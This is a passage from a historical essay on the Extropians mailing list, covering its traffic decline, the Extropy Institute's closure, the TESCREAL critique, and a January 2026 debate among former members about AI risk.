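| July 1996 to September 1998 | 35 | 13,000 |
| September 1998 to January 2000 | 47 | 17,000 |
| January 2000 to October 2001 | 68 | 25,000 |
| October 2001 to August 2002 | 55 | 20,000 |
| October 2003 to May 2006 (extropy-chat) | 28 | 10,000 |
| May 2006 to about 2025 (extropy-chat) | 14 | 5,000 |

Traffic on the Extropians list grew while members were founding the other lists, and peaked after SL4 opened. SL4's whole archive holds about 21,000 messages, fewer than the Extropians list received in its busiest year. The specialist lists therefore cannot have drawn away most of the older list's traffic, though they may have drawn away the people who wrote most about AI.

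The list was still lively in 2002 by the available measures, though there is no yearly count of active authors and the samples are hard to compare. Twenty-nine people wrote the hundred consecutive messages from autumn 1999, and in 2002 Russell said that about thirty people were posting each day. *List sociograms* (Sandberg, 2002) maps who answered whom on 1 August that year. Five people in a heated exchange, including Lorrey and the prolific Spudboy, were at the centre of the map.

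The subject matter seems to have changed more. In April 2001 Brian Atkins, director of the Singularity Institute, compared 26 subject lines from 1996 with 26 recent ones. The older set includes "Controlling AI", "AI at all costs" and "The SI That Ate Chicago". The recent set includes "Dead Chickens" and "Foot and Mouth Outbreak Intentional?", and only "RoboDog Kills Man" is even possibly about AI. Atkins was angry and chose the lines himself, so the comparison is only an illustration. He conceded that there were "still plenty of good threads".

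Sandberg made a better count that October. He stopped posting for a day to avoid distorting the result, and sorted 117 messages by subject. Nine were clearly extropian, 22 were on related subjects such as new technology and the treatment of motion sickness, and 83 were mostly about politics, terrorism, religion and banter. These figures add up to 114, not 117. Many of the best posts were copies of things written elsewhere. He thought the list read like a social forum for the staff of a big technology company.

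His sample came less than four weeks after the attacks of 11 September, when most forums were probably talking about terrorism, and he acknowledged that this could have biased it. There is no equivalent count for 1996. The sample from autumn 1999 already had far more about religion than about AI. In the archive's first weeks, a subscriber quoted in *Extropians list archives* complained of the "complete absence of technically flavoured discussions", and More replied that topics came and went. Some people remembered the summer of 1996 as typical, but it was an unusually good run of threads.

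### Why it happened

Political quarrels can explain the change of subject but not a fall in traffic, because they generated traffic. They did harm by weakening the incentive to write anything demanding. When Atkins complained, Goertzel answered that a core group could save a list by keeping up excellent threads and ignoring the rest, and then said he was going to "do some more actual work instead". John Marlow, who quoted Goertzel, had privately asked members for a more serious transhumanist list and was told that this one was "the cream of the crop". In October Spike Jones, who called himself one of the worst offenders, proposed a week without politics, which was unlikely to bring back people who had found better uses for their time.

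The largest visible drop comes between 2002 and the early years of extropy-chat, when traffic halved. The old list had technical trouble in between, and several months may have passed before its successor opened. An interruption like that makes leaving easier for people who are already considering it. It also fits the dates better than blogs do, since Overcoming Bias did not start until late 2006. Blogs could account for the second halving, but an average over almost twenty years does not show when that happened.

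The Institute's closure came too late to have caused the first drop. On 3 May 2006 its president, Vita-More (2006), told members in *ANNOUNCE* that the board had voted unanimously to close it. She counted both email lists among its achievements, wrote nothing about ending the surviving one, and wanted the next effort to go into promoting the Proactionary Principle. Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* took the claim that the mission was "essentially completed" fairly seriously, noting that transhumanism had become prominent enough for the scholar Francis Fukuyama to call it the world's most dangerous idea. Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End* (2006) treated the announcement as formal confirmation of something that had already happened, which fits the list's traffic better. "Essentially completed" is also a generous description for an organisation that had been losing paying members since the 1990s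 and whose goals included indefinite life.

Extropy-chat carried on without the Institute. Some of its subscribers have been arguing with each other since the 1990s and now discuss existing AI systems.

### The quarrel over the legacy

Critics of transhumanists were linking worry about AI to Extropian politics well before AI companies became rich. In an exchange on Amor Mundi's *superlative summary* (2007), someone defending this worry agreed that libertarian ideologues were common in transhumanist circles and said they frustrated him. He said attacks on libertarianism or extropianism did not concern him because he held neither view, and he found Bostrom's argument about future people convincing without either.

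The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In the journal *First Monday* in 2024, they argued that these movements overlap in members and ideas, descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and supply much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence (AGI). They also argued that companies use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised people, and that researchers should instead build systems for well-defined tasks.

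The Extropians' admirers claim nearly as much influence for them. *The Future Is Extropian* presents Bitcoin, AGI, rationalism and prediction markets as products of the same assumptions. The Roots of Progress newsletter, by contrast, suggested that the community "sort of disbanded without directly accomplishing much". That remark provoked More's comment there crediting Extropians with Bitcoin and neural networks.

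The list's links to the safety groups are well documented and involve people who were central to the early field. Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins met on the list before they founded the Singularity Institute, LessWrong grew out of a blog that Hanson and Yudkowsky shared, and Bostrom and Sandberg worked together at the Future of Humanity Institute.

The evidence linking the list to the AI companies is weaker. Legg worked with Voss and a former list administrator before he co-founded DeepMind. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind to find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted him to stop developing AGI, but the claim is plausible. However, it concerns what Yudkowsky did years after he left the list, and people can keep an interest they developed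 on a forum without keeping the forum's politics. The companies' methods came from university researchers, who were developing neural networks before the list existed, while list members expected somebody to design a seed AI. More's claim to that invention therefore fails.

The charge of eugenics is the hardest to test. In his principles, More told people to improve themselves and to influence others only by example and persuasion, which rules out the compulsory programmes of the last century. Gebru and Torres could answer that a movement devoted to raising intelligence can rank people without compelling anyone, and Bostrom's 1996 email shows that at least one leading member did rank races. But the list's arguments about AI, such as whether a machine will keep its goals or have a use for human atoms, do not depend on beliefs about heredity. Gebru and Torres have a stronger case about where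 the movement directed its effort. Members of the list treated the arrival of superhuman minds as the main event in history, and some of the people who adopted that view there, or had it confirmed, went on to raise money to act on it.

### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Max More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online to argue about AI again. Voss introduced them. Giulio Prisco, who describes himself as firmly in the pro-AI camp, watched the edited video and wrote about it for Mindplex.

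Max More argued that not using AGI carries its own risk, because everyone alive is ageing and dying, and AGI could help. Brown made the same argument on the list in 1999. It has the same weakness now as it did then, because a delay that lowers the risk of extinction could save more lives than would be lost while waiting. More's position has hardly changed since 1996, when he also preferred systems that augment people.

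Yudkowsky held that anyone who builds a superintelligence with today's methods will kill everybody. Developers cannot inspect the inside of a large language model, so they do not know why it does what it does. He now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. He would count it a success if humanity survived, even if it meant a conventional war. In *The Plan to Singularity* he had wanted supporters to evade any regulation of AI.

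Yudkowsky has reversed his view on delaying superintelligence but kept some of his premises. On the list he argued that destroying the world takes fewer resources every year, and concluded that superintelligence had to come quickly. In the debate he restated this idea as "Moore's Law of Mad Science", his saying that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months, and used it to support caution. He has also returned, in a way, to his 1998 opinion that programmers cannot choose where a superintelligence ends up, but he no longer hopes that it will end up in the right place unaided. On his website he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete" and argues, as Bostrom told him in 1999, that self-modifying minds will tend to keep the motives they started with.

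Prisco records Sandberg's part in the dispute over who invented the paperclip example, but attributes no view on the danger to him. He doesn't say who made several other arguments, so some may be Sandberg's. One was for a "technological immune system" of vaccines and other defences, similar to what Sandberg wanted against nanotechnology in 1997. Others were for using several imperfect layers of safeguards rather than demanding perfect safety, or for trade and mutual concessions with AIs, which Hanson had defended in 1996. Someone again suggested that people should augment their own brains, and Yudkowsky was again sceptical.

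Vita-More, whose early opinions on AI are not well documented, told the others, "We're all good people. We've known each other for decades." She added that they were not aligned, and Prisco took this as a reason to accept some misalignment in machines too. But the four could disagree safely for thirty years because none of them had the power to overrule the other three.
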